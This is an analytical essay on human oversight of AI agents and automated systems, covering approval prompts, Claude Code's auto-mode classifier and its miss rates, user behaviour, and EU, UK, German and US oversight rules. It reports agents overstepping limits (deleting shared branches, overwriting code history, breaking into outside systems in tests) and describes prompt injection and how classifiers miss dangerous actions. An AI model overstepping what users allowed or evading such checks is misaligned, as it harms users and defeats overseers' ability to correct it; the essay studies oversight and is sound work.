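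| Kind of clause | Example | Can a user comply after a night away? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outcomes | The user answers for transactions that a dot makes | Yes |
| Duty to review results | The user checks ChatGPT's results before relying on them | Yes |
| Duty to monitor while the agent runs | The user stops the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site | No |
| No stated duty | Routine coding in Claude Code's auto mode | There is nothing to comply with |

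The last example is based on Anthropic's August announcement, which recommends human review only for high-stakes changes. Users may still be liable for what the agent does in routine work, because liability doesn't depend on whether they had a duty to watch it.

If a dot books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day while its user sleeps, the user is responsible for the transaction under OpenAI's terms. They would be just as responsible if they had watched every click and overlooked the date, or if the airline's website had shown everyone the wrong date. The clause determines who pays without specifying whether anyone should have been watching. These duties can also fall to different people, as when a company hires someone to watch its agent but pays for the agent's mistakes itself.

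The first clause gives users a good reason to watch the agent as closely as the risk deserves, because they bear the losses from its mistakes, and one could argue that this makes the other clauses unnecessary. But to judge how closely to watch, users need to know how often the agent fails and how many of its failures they would catch. They see only their own tasks, while the developer can study millions of sessions. The losses may also fall on people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, such as those named in a confidential file that a dot sends to the wrong address.

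The oversight clause for dots does more than assign the loss. It covers the instructions and limits that the user sets beforehand, as well as the review of "actions and communications". It sensibly ties the amount of oversight to the possible consequences, but it doesn't specify when the review should happen. Reading a dot's emails on Friday would count as a review even if the dot had sent them on Monday.

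The clause on purchases gives more concrete instructions, but it requires users to monitor their bank account, so their duty begins only after the money has left. This can work well for a card payment that the bank is willing to reverse, but badly for a non-refundable flight. Customers who pay through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service, must also accept separate terms.

OpenAI has become more permissive about money. Its first ChatGPT agent refused high-risk tasks such as financial transfers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* also told users not to automate investment transactions, or to make automated decisions about credit, jobs or housing "without human involvement". "Involvement" is a weak word, because a manager who approves 200 loan decisions without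 reading them has still been involved in every one.

For companies, the usual duty is to review results. In its business terms, OpenAI makes customers "solely responsible" for how they use the output and for evaluating it, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". That wording suits a chatbot, whose answer does nothing until somebody uses it. An agent can act on its own output before anybody has evaluated it. (Whether courts would enforce any of these clauses is a separate question.)

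### How the supervision modes work

If someone asks ChatGPT to invite three clients to a meeting, it might read the calendar, draft the invitation and then show an approval prompt with the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user can decline, allow only this action, or allow it along with future low-risk actions from the same account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" button, which ends the prompts for supported actions. A user who only wants to get past one prompt can therefore turn off many later ones.

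Users can also approve a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude lists the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit the list before Claude acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that people most want to exercise judgement at this level. But a step that looks harmless in a plan can go wrong in its details. For example, an agent carrying out the step "Delete old branches" might delete versions of the code that colleagues still use.

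OpenAI's first ChatGPT agent, which the company has since withdrawn, switched to a "watch mode" on certain websites that required the user's supervision. The agent paused when the user became inactive, even though it had no question to ask. This resembles a car that withdraws assistance from an inattentive driver, but activity doesn't prove attention, since a user can move the mouse without reading the screen. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser, which now handles such tasks, describe confirmations and takeovers but no watch mode.

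In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI told users that "it remains important to monitor" the agent, even with watch mode. The agent could also repeat a task every day, week or month, and a user who followed this advice would have had to monitor every run.

In a takeover, the user completes a step of the task. When the cloud browser reaches a sign-in page, a second AI model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a secure form that sends it directly to the remote browser, so the model running the task never receives it. ChatGPT then continues with access to the account and keeps that access for later tasks until the session expires, so the next task may not pause at sign-in. The procedure requires the user's input and protects their password, but it provides no oversight of what the agent does after sign-in.

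The cloud browser also requests a takeover when it gets stuck. This is similar to a Level 3 car's takeover request but much less urgent, because a web page can usually wait until the user is free.

Claude Code has a bypass mode that lets every command run without approval, and its developers named the setting `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. OpenAI's "Auto approve" setting is more limited. ChatGPT checks each new web address itself and asks the user only if the address seems unsafe. Another setting, "Always allow", lets ChatGPT open any website, and OpenAI recommends against it. With either setting, ChatGPT still asks the user to confirm a payment or another consequential action.

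### Automated checks in place of prompts

In auto mode, a second AI model takes over the decisions that the user used to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review these later and undo them.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed command. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision.
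3. A fast first check gives a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually tries a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If it is running without an interface through which it could ask anyone, it shuts the process down.

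In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent found the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it had treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

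Other companies have similar systems. OpenAI's Auto-review checks important actions that involve connected tools before they happen. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. Only about 7 per cent of chats that use it interrupt the user. In most chats, therefore, the user sees no prompt and gets no reminder to watch what the agent is doing.

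Scheduled runs don't require anyone to be present even at the start. ChatGPT Work can wait for new messages in a company's Slack or Microsoft Teams channels, update a document from them and share important changes with the team. The user can set permissions beforehand and read the document afterwards. If the agent needs approval during the run, it waits. Users are least likely to look at the runs that never stop for approval.

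### What people do with these settings

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can observe how people supervise the agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) found that people use full auto-approve more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20 per cent of them, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40 per cent.

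Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. Those with about ten sessions behind them interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. (A turn is the work Claude does before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees this as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

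The median turn that users supervised lasted about 45 seconds, far too short for the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention that psychologists observe over half an hour. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of these stops and 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

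| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
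| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic calls an agent's decision to stop and ask the user an important kind of oversight. Most of these stops look more like requests for input, because Claude needed a decision, a fact or a password to continue. They are still useful, since an agent that asks about a vague request is less likely to do the wrong thing. But they depend on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, which Claude failed to do in the break-ins described earlier. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

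The study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Overall, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. The involvement figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a human where there was none. They also don't measure whether the person was paying attention.

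In later figures from Claude Code, users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts at the time Anthropic described the design of auto mode, and 97 per cent by August 2026. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Many people also avoided prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and in June about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

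Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people click "yes" by reflex after too many prompts. That may be right, but the figure alone can't establish it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of the proposed actions if that share were harmless. The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands that researchers had slipped into their prompts, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

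### The case for fewer prompts

Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People who find the prompts intolerable may then turn them off and lose all protection. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

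Fewer prompts could also make the remaining ones easier to judge. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a classifier has the error rates of Anthropic's early version. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. If a person were asked about only the flagged actions, about one prompt in six would involve a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 if they were asked about every action. People are much better at finding common targets than rare ones, so they would probably catch a larger share of the dangerous actions they saw. However, the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt.

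In auto mode, Claude usually receives the block first and looks for another way to proceed, so the system doesn't use people in this way. A human reviewer who read all 100,000 prompts would have to catch more than 83 of the 100 dangerous actions to do better than the classifier. Anthropic concedes that some people can do this, and that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully.

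Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode. If cautious people kept manual approval for work on live databases and used auto mode for everything else, manual sessions would look more dangerous even if the approval prompts helped. The percentages also leave out sessions that were never flagged.

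Anthropic concluded from its February study that lawmakers should not require human approval of every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later evidence supports this. If people approve almost everything and miss most planted dangers, requiring another approval will add little protection. Anthropic would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

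The evidence that experienced users monitor their agents is much weaker. A user with approval prompts can object by clicking "no", which doesn't count as an interruption. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to object while the agent is working, so the interruption rate would rise even if people objected no more often. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The figures average over all sessions, so some of the extra interruptions could come from people who still had prompts.

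Like any log of interventions, the interruption rate also leaves out the mistakes that people missed. Let *e* be the share of turns with a serious error, *c* the share of those errors that the user catches by interrupting, and *o* the share of turns that the user interrupts for other reasons. Then

interruption rate = *e* × *c* + *o*

The same rise from 5 to 9 per cent could hide a large decline in oversight, as in these invented figures:

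| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a serious error (*e*) | 8% | 20% |
| Errors caught (*c*) | 50% | 30% |
| Other interruptions (*o*) | 1% | 3% |
| **Interruption rate** | **5%** | **9%** |
| **Turns with a missed error** | **4%** | **14%** |

The experienced user in this example interrupts almost twice as often but has become worse at catching errors and misses more than three times as many. Other values would give the same interruption rates with better oversight. Finding out which is true would require counting the errors independently, for example by having experts re-examine a sample of finished sessions.

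Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own employees fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign about the agent, and the rise among outside users as a good sign about their monitoring. Both readings may be correct, but they depend on other evidence, such as the success rate. Software is also easier to check than some other kinds of work, because programmers can run the code and see whether it works. A lawyer may need as long to check a contract written by an agent as to write one.

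If Anthropic's experiment reflects real work, typical users are safer with auto mode even if they stop watching altogether, because the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86 per cent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

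In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. By the rule of three, that would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.4 per cent, but the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If the repetitions added nothing new, the bound would be about 4 per cent, and real attackers might use methods that none of the scenarios covered. The result is also weak evidence of the classifier's value, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded when the same models ran in bypass mode.

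Willison would like more independent confirmation, and gives an example of an attack that might still get through. A project's instructions could tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, using an ordinary-looking package that secretly sends out the user's data. The command resembles many legitimate ones, so a tired programmer might well approve it too. Willison would prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

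## What do oversight laws and policies require of the human?

OpenAI's terms leave users to work out how closely to watch an agent. Lawmakers and government departments have written rules that call for "human oversight", "human judgment" or "human involvement". These similar phrases can cover different requirements. One rule may require a person to act before a system's result takes effect, while another requires only that someone be able to stop it.

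| Rule | Must a person act first? | Must a person watch? | Must a person be able to stop or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | No | The organisation must monitor, as the instructions specify | Yes |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, usually two people | As above | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | No | Usually, if the person affected asks |
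| UK data law since 2025 | Mainly where sensitive data is involved | No | Yes, if the person affected asks |
| US semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, by selecting the target | No | Not by definition |
| US operator-supervised weapons | No, once activated | Implied but not stated | Yes |
| UK user-in-charge | Only after a takeover request | No | Can take control |
| UK "no user in charge" | No | Not continuously | A licensed operator deals with problems |
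| German conditional automation | Only when asked, or when the need is obvious | No, but must stay ready to notice | Can take control |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | No | No | Yes |

Hardly any of these rules directly require anyone to watch the system. The EU AI Act comes closest, but it places the duty on an organisation rather than on the person at the screen.

### The EU AI Act and the ability to oversee

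The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle law. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule. The rule addresses the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed.

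Suppose an employer buys software that ranks applicants, and a recruiter oversees it. The provider must enable the recruiter to understand what the software can't do, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its rankings correctly. The recruiter must also be able to ignore or reverse a ranking and to stop the software safely. The provider must also enable the recruiter to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

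Article 14 requires that the recruiter be *able* to do all of these things, but it doesn't oblige the recruiter to do any of them. Summaries of the law often imply that it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), for example, begins its list with what overseers should be able to do, then says they "should remain aware" of automation bias and override decisions when necessary. A recruiter who approves 300 rankings in an afternoon without reading them has failed at oversight in the ordinary sense, but the provider may still have complied fully with Article 14.

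Article 26 covers the deployer, which in this example is the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend use and report the problem if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The instructions for a hiring tool might require a monthly comparison of rejection rates, while those for other software might require someone to be present throughout. The amount of supervision the law requires therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions. A provider could protect itself by writing "supervise at all times", as Tesla did on its website, although Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the context of use.

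The Act also requires oversight measures to suit the system's "level of autonomy". Nothing in it supports the common mistake of assuming that a system that needs less input also needs less oversight.

None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 now apply from these dates:

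| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but narrowed what counts as a safety function. Software no longer counts if its provider says it is intended solely for user assistance, convenience or automation. SAE's driving levels have the same weakness, because they too depend on what the manufacturer intends. The European Union also relaxed a general duty on AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. Article 26 separately requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

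### Rules that require a person to take part in a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires human input into some decisions but does not require anyone to monitor the software. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that wants to refuse a loan must therefore involve a person, unless the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

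An obvious way around such a rule is to have an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision.

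The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every application for a consumer loan when the score was low. The judges also saw that the lender couldn't explain the score and that, under SCHUFA's reading, the agency could explain it but would have no duty to do so.

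The judgment is based on how much the human contributed to the decision, rather than on who formally made it. But it does not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, as it was with Claude Code's permission prompts. A loan officer who carefully examined every file might still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because the score was accurate. To distinguish that officer from one who simply followed the score, a court would need to know what happened when the score was wrong.

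The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a test of this kind. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The involvement of the manager in the previous section, who approves 200 loan decisions without reading them, would hardly be meaningful.

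But the same Act made human input less necessary. Organisations in the UK may now take most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about it and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. So the UK has a clearer test than the EU of whether a human took part, but it requires a human to take part in fewer decisions. EU law may change too. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

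The AI Act specifically requires human input for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, stresses the word "separately", which means the second person can't simply countersign the first one's conclusion.

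A second reviewer catches more errors when the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If each wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches, both will then confirm only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the same blurred photograph misleads both of them, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. The Act allows national or EU law to waive the second check if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

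Safin and Balta call a fixed pause of this kind a *checkpoint*. It occurs at a set step whatever the quality of the system's output. This makes it easy to audit, because a log can record whether two people confirmed a match, though not how carefully they looked. Checkpoints suit decisions that can wait, like those about a loan or an identification, much better than driving decisions in traffic.

### Weapons that a person aims and weapons that a person can stop

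The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines *semi-autonomous* weapons by human input. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive defines *operator-supervised* weapons by the operator's ability to intervene. They select and engage targets themselves, but their design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

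The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how much a person can do after firing. A "fire and forget" missile that homes in on a target chosen by its operator therefore counts as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. If a ship's defensive gun picks out incoming missiles by itself, it is autonomous, even with a sailor beside it ready to stop it.

The Pentagon's definitions blur input and oversight by using "intervention" for both. An autonomous weapon is one that can act "without further intervention by an operator", where "intervention" means input. A few lines later, operators "intervene" to end an engagement that has gone wrong, which is oversight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that such imprecision can lead to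 dangerous mistakes when forces deploy the weapons.

No definition in the directive requires the operator to watch. To stop an engagement in time, an operator must notice that it is going wrong, but the directive leaves this to training, procedures and the design of the controls. It does require the interface to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, a requirement worth copying elsewhere. The overall policy is looser, and calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each target.

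Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment, such as missiles or drones. In a massed attack, an operator may have a few seconds for each target, so supervision may add very little safety. The other conditions justify the exemption better, because a gun that fires only at incoming objects near a ship is less likely to kill the wrong people, and the crew could die waiting for a human decision.

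Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review. Their software may find, identify and prioritise targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. For example, an officer might approve a list of 50 targets that software has compiled and ranked. A court applying the SCHUFA test would ask how strongly the officer drew on the list, but the directive's definition contains no comparable test. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

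The directive's 2023 definitions may soon change, if they haven't already. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the department was doing to prevent a hurried revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies. The update was still pending in July, and the deadline passed on 3 September.

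The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network.

### Staying ready without watching the road

Road law in the UK and Germany distinguishes monitoring the road from being ready to take over. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a *user-in-charge* is someone who sits where they could control the car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. They don't have to monitor the road, and they can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

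The immunity covers only the tasks assigned to the car. Users remain responsible for things like insurance, and must be fit to drive in case the car needs them. When the car issues a "transition demand" (the Act's term for a takeover request), it must give them time to respond. Their immunity for the driving ends when that time runs out, even if they ignored the demand. The law therefore punishes users for failing to respond, but not for missing a hazard they had no duty to look for.

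On a "no user in charge" journey, everyone in the vehicle is a passenger and nobody has to be ready to intervene. A licensed operator has to deal with problems such as a breakdown. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report was the basis for the Act, described this operator's role as oversight but did not expect its staff to watch every vehicle's surroundings continuously. Waymo's arrangement in the United States is similar. The Act is not yet fully in force, so British courts haven't had to decide any hard cases.

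German law has a similar rule, though it still calls the person at the wheel the driver. Since 2017, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls while a conditional automation system drives. They must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, so that they can take over without delay if the system signals them to. A driver may therefore answer emails in a traffic jam, but may not sleep or wear headphones that drown out the alarm.

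Reacting to an alarm is a much easier task than spotting a rare failure that nothing announces. The research on vigilance concerns mostly the latter, so it is no argument against a readiness duty. (How much time a takeover needs, and what UN driving regulations require of the car meanwhile, is a matter for the next section.)

An alarm can't alert the driver to a failure that the system doesn't detect. The German statute partly covers this case. Even without an alarm, drivers must take over if they recognise, or should recognise from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. If the car brakes hard three times on an empty road, a driver can't go on reading and blame the missing alarm. But this duty is hard to reconcile with the permission to look away, since a driver who is lawfully answering emails may miss something obvious to a person watching the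 road. The clause makes sense only if it covers what an inattentive person would notice anyway, such as violent braking or smoke.

A German law of 2021 added a role for vehicles that need no driver. It defines the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, as a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor must act when the vehicle alerts them, but doesn't have to follow the whole journey.

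### A policy addressed to the model

Some oversight policies place the duty on the system. On 22 January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company explains that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic reasons that a model may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude may disagree with an instruction or decline to follow it, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people legitimately responsible for it to avoid correction or shutdown.

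"Oversight" here means people's continuing ability to correct the system, whether or not anyone is watching a particular task. If Claude Code runs overnight in auto mode, the constitution doesn't require the user to wake up and check. It requires Claude to leave the logs intact, not to disable the software that checks its actions, and to stop when told. These requirements would be the same if the user were reading every line.

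The two kinds of oversight depend on each other. Even constant monitoring won't let a user correct a model that hides what it is doing, and a model's willingness to accept any correction doesn't make it safer if nobody knows that it needs correcting. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment when its models broke into outside computer systems during tests, but one of those incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.

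Restrictions on how customers may use a model are different from Anthropic's constitution, which governs how the model should behave towards the people who can correct it. For example, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon retaliated.

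### Can an oversight requirement make things worse?

Ben Green made the best-known case against policies requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

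In the first of the argument's two steps, Green reviewed experiments and field studies and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often get no better at telling the two apart when the software's advice comes with an explanation. The more informative display in the study of web-browsing agents was similarly disappointing.

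The second step concerns policies that rely on such people anyway. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can reassure the public and the courts by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the official catches few errors, the requirement has made harm more likely, because it let the agency adopt a system that it might otherwise have had to reject. Green adds that the requirement also lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the official.

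This second step also depends on what would have happened without the requirement. If the agency would have dropped the algorithm, Green is right that the promise of oversight did harm. If it would have run the same algorithm with no human, even a supervisor who caught 20 per cent of the errors would be an improvement, unless wrong overrides cancelled out the gain.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. For example, an agency that wanted caseworkers to check fraud alerts would first have to test how many false alerts caseworkers catch. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends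 this approach as a remedy for the AI Act's reliance on human supervisors. Walter, an interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

The AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of it. But awareness is a poor remedy, since instructions and warnings mostly failed to help in the driving experiments described earlier. The Act also places this requirement on the provider, while the deployer controls much of what causes the bias. A recruiter with 20 seconds for each application may know about automation bias and still have no time to do anything except agree. Article 26 could help if regulators read its requirement of "necessary support" to include enough time.

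Evidence published since Green's paper mostly supports the first step of the argument. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Better preparation might have improved the result, since the participants had no long training in the system and interviews suggested that they wanted guidance on when to override it.

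Another reply is that oversight fails only when certain conditions are not met. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. This list is more useful than a demand for "meaningful" involvement because it shows that a stop button provides only the first of these. But an agency can't learn from the list whether its own staff meet the conditions. The drivers on Volvo's test track had brakes, a clear view and every reason to avoid a crash, yet more than a quarter hit the obstacle. Only a test revealed the problem, and Green wants agencies to carry out such tests.

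People may also want a human involved in a decision for reasons other than catching errors. Safin and Balta cite research by Diebel and colleagues (2025) in which people regarded decisions fully delegated to AI as procedurally less fair than those in which a human stayed involved. A rejected applicant may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to somebody who can respond, which is a good argument for the GDPR's right to human intervention. The same perception of fairness could also produce the legitimising effect, because an official who never reads the file might make a decision seem fairer without improving it.

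Green's critique applies most strongly to rules that depend on someone spotting errors in a long series of mostly correct results, such as the AI Act's rules for hiring software. It applies less to the right to contest a decision, because the person harmed points out the error, so the official doesn't have to find it. It also applies little to the UK's user-in-charge, who only has to respond to an alarm.

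Institutional oversight would have its own difficulties. A public review before adoption takes time and expertise, and an agency eager to buy a system could commission a flattering study. A review before adoption also can't detect faults that later software updates introduce, so somebody would still have to monitor the system in use. However, Green's requirement of evidence could be adopted without the rest of the proposal. Article 14 already requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and the standards that will define this word in practice are among those running late. Their drafters could still require providers to measure how many errors a typical supervisor catches.

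## How can a duty to watch be written so that a person can meet it?

A usable duty to watch specifies who watches, which signals they watch for, how soon they must notice a problem and what they may do about it. It also states how many systems they watch and for how long, what happens when their attention lapses, and what the system records. An instruction to "supervise the system at all times" makes somebody responsible without telling them what to look for, how fast to react or what they may do about a problem.

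### The parts of the duty

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: power, information, self-control and suitable intentions. Each condition rules out some common mistakes in writing a duty to watch.

A company should give the duty to one named person per shift, because if it gives the duty to "the team", each member can assume that someone else is watching. That person shouldn't have a second duty that conflicts with the first. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must correct unfair rankings produced by hiring software but must also invite only the best candidates. If the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the rankings unchanged.

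A duty to watch has to name specific signals, such as "the car crosses a lane marking without indicating" or "the agent runs a command that deletes files outside its project folder". "Watch for errors" doesn't do this, because the supervisor would already have to know what an error looks like. The supervisor also has to be able to see the signal while there is still time to act. A log that updates only when the task ends is useful for a review but comes too late to stop anything.

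Supervisors also need powers that work. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a decision that the workplace ignores. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. People without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than people with one. These feelings don't show whether people detected fewer problems, but people who think they can't affect the result have little reason to keep looking.

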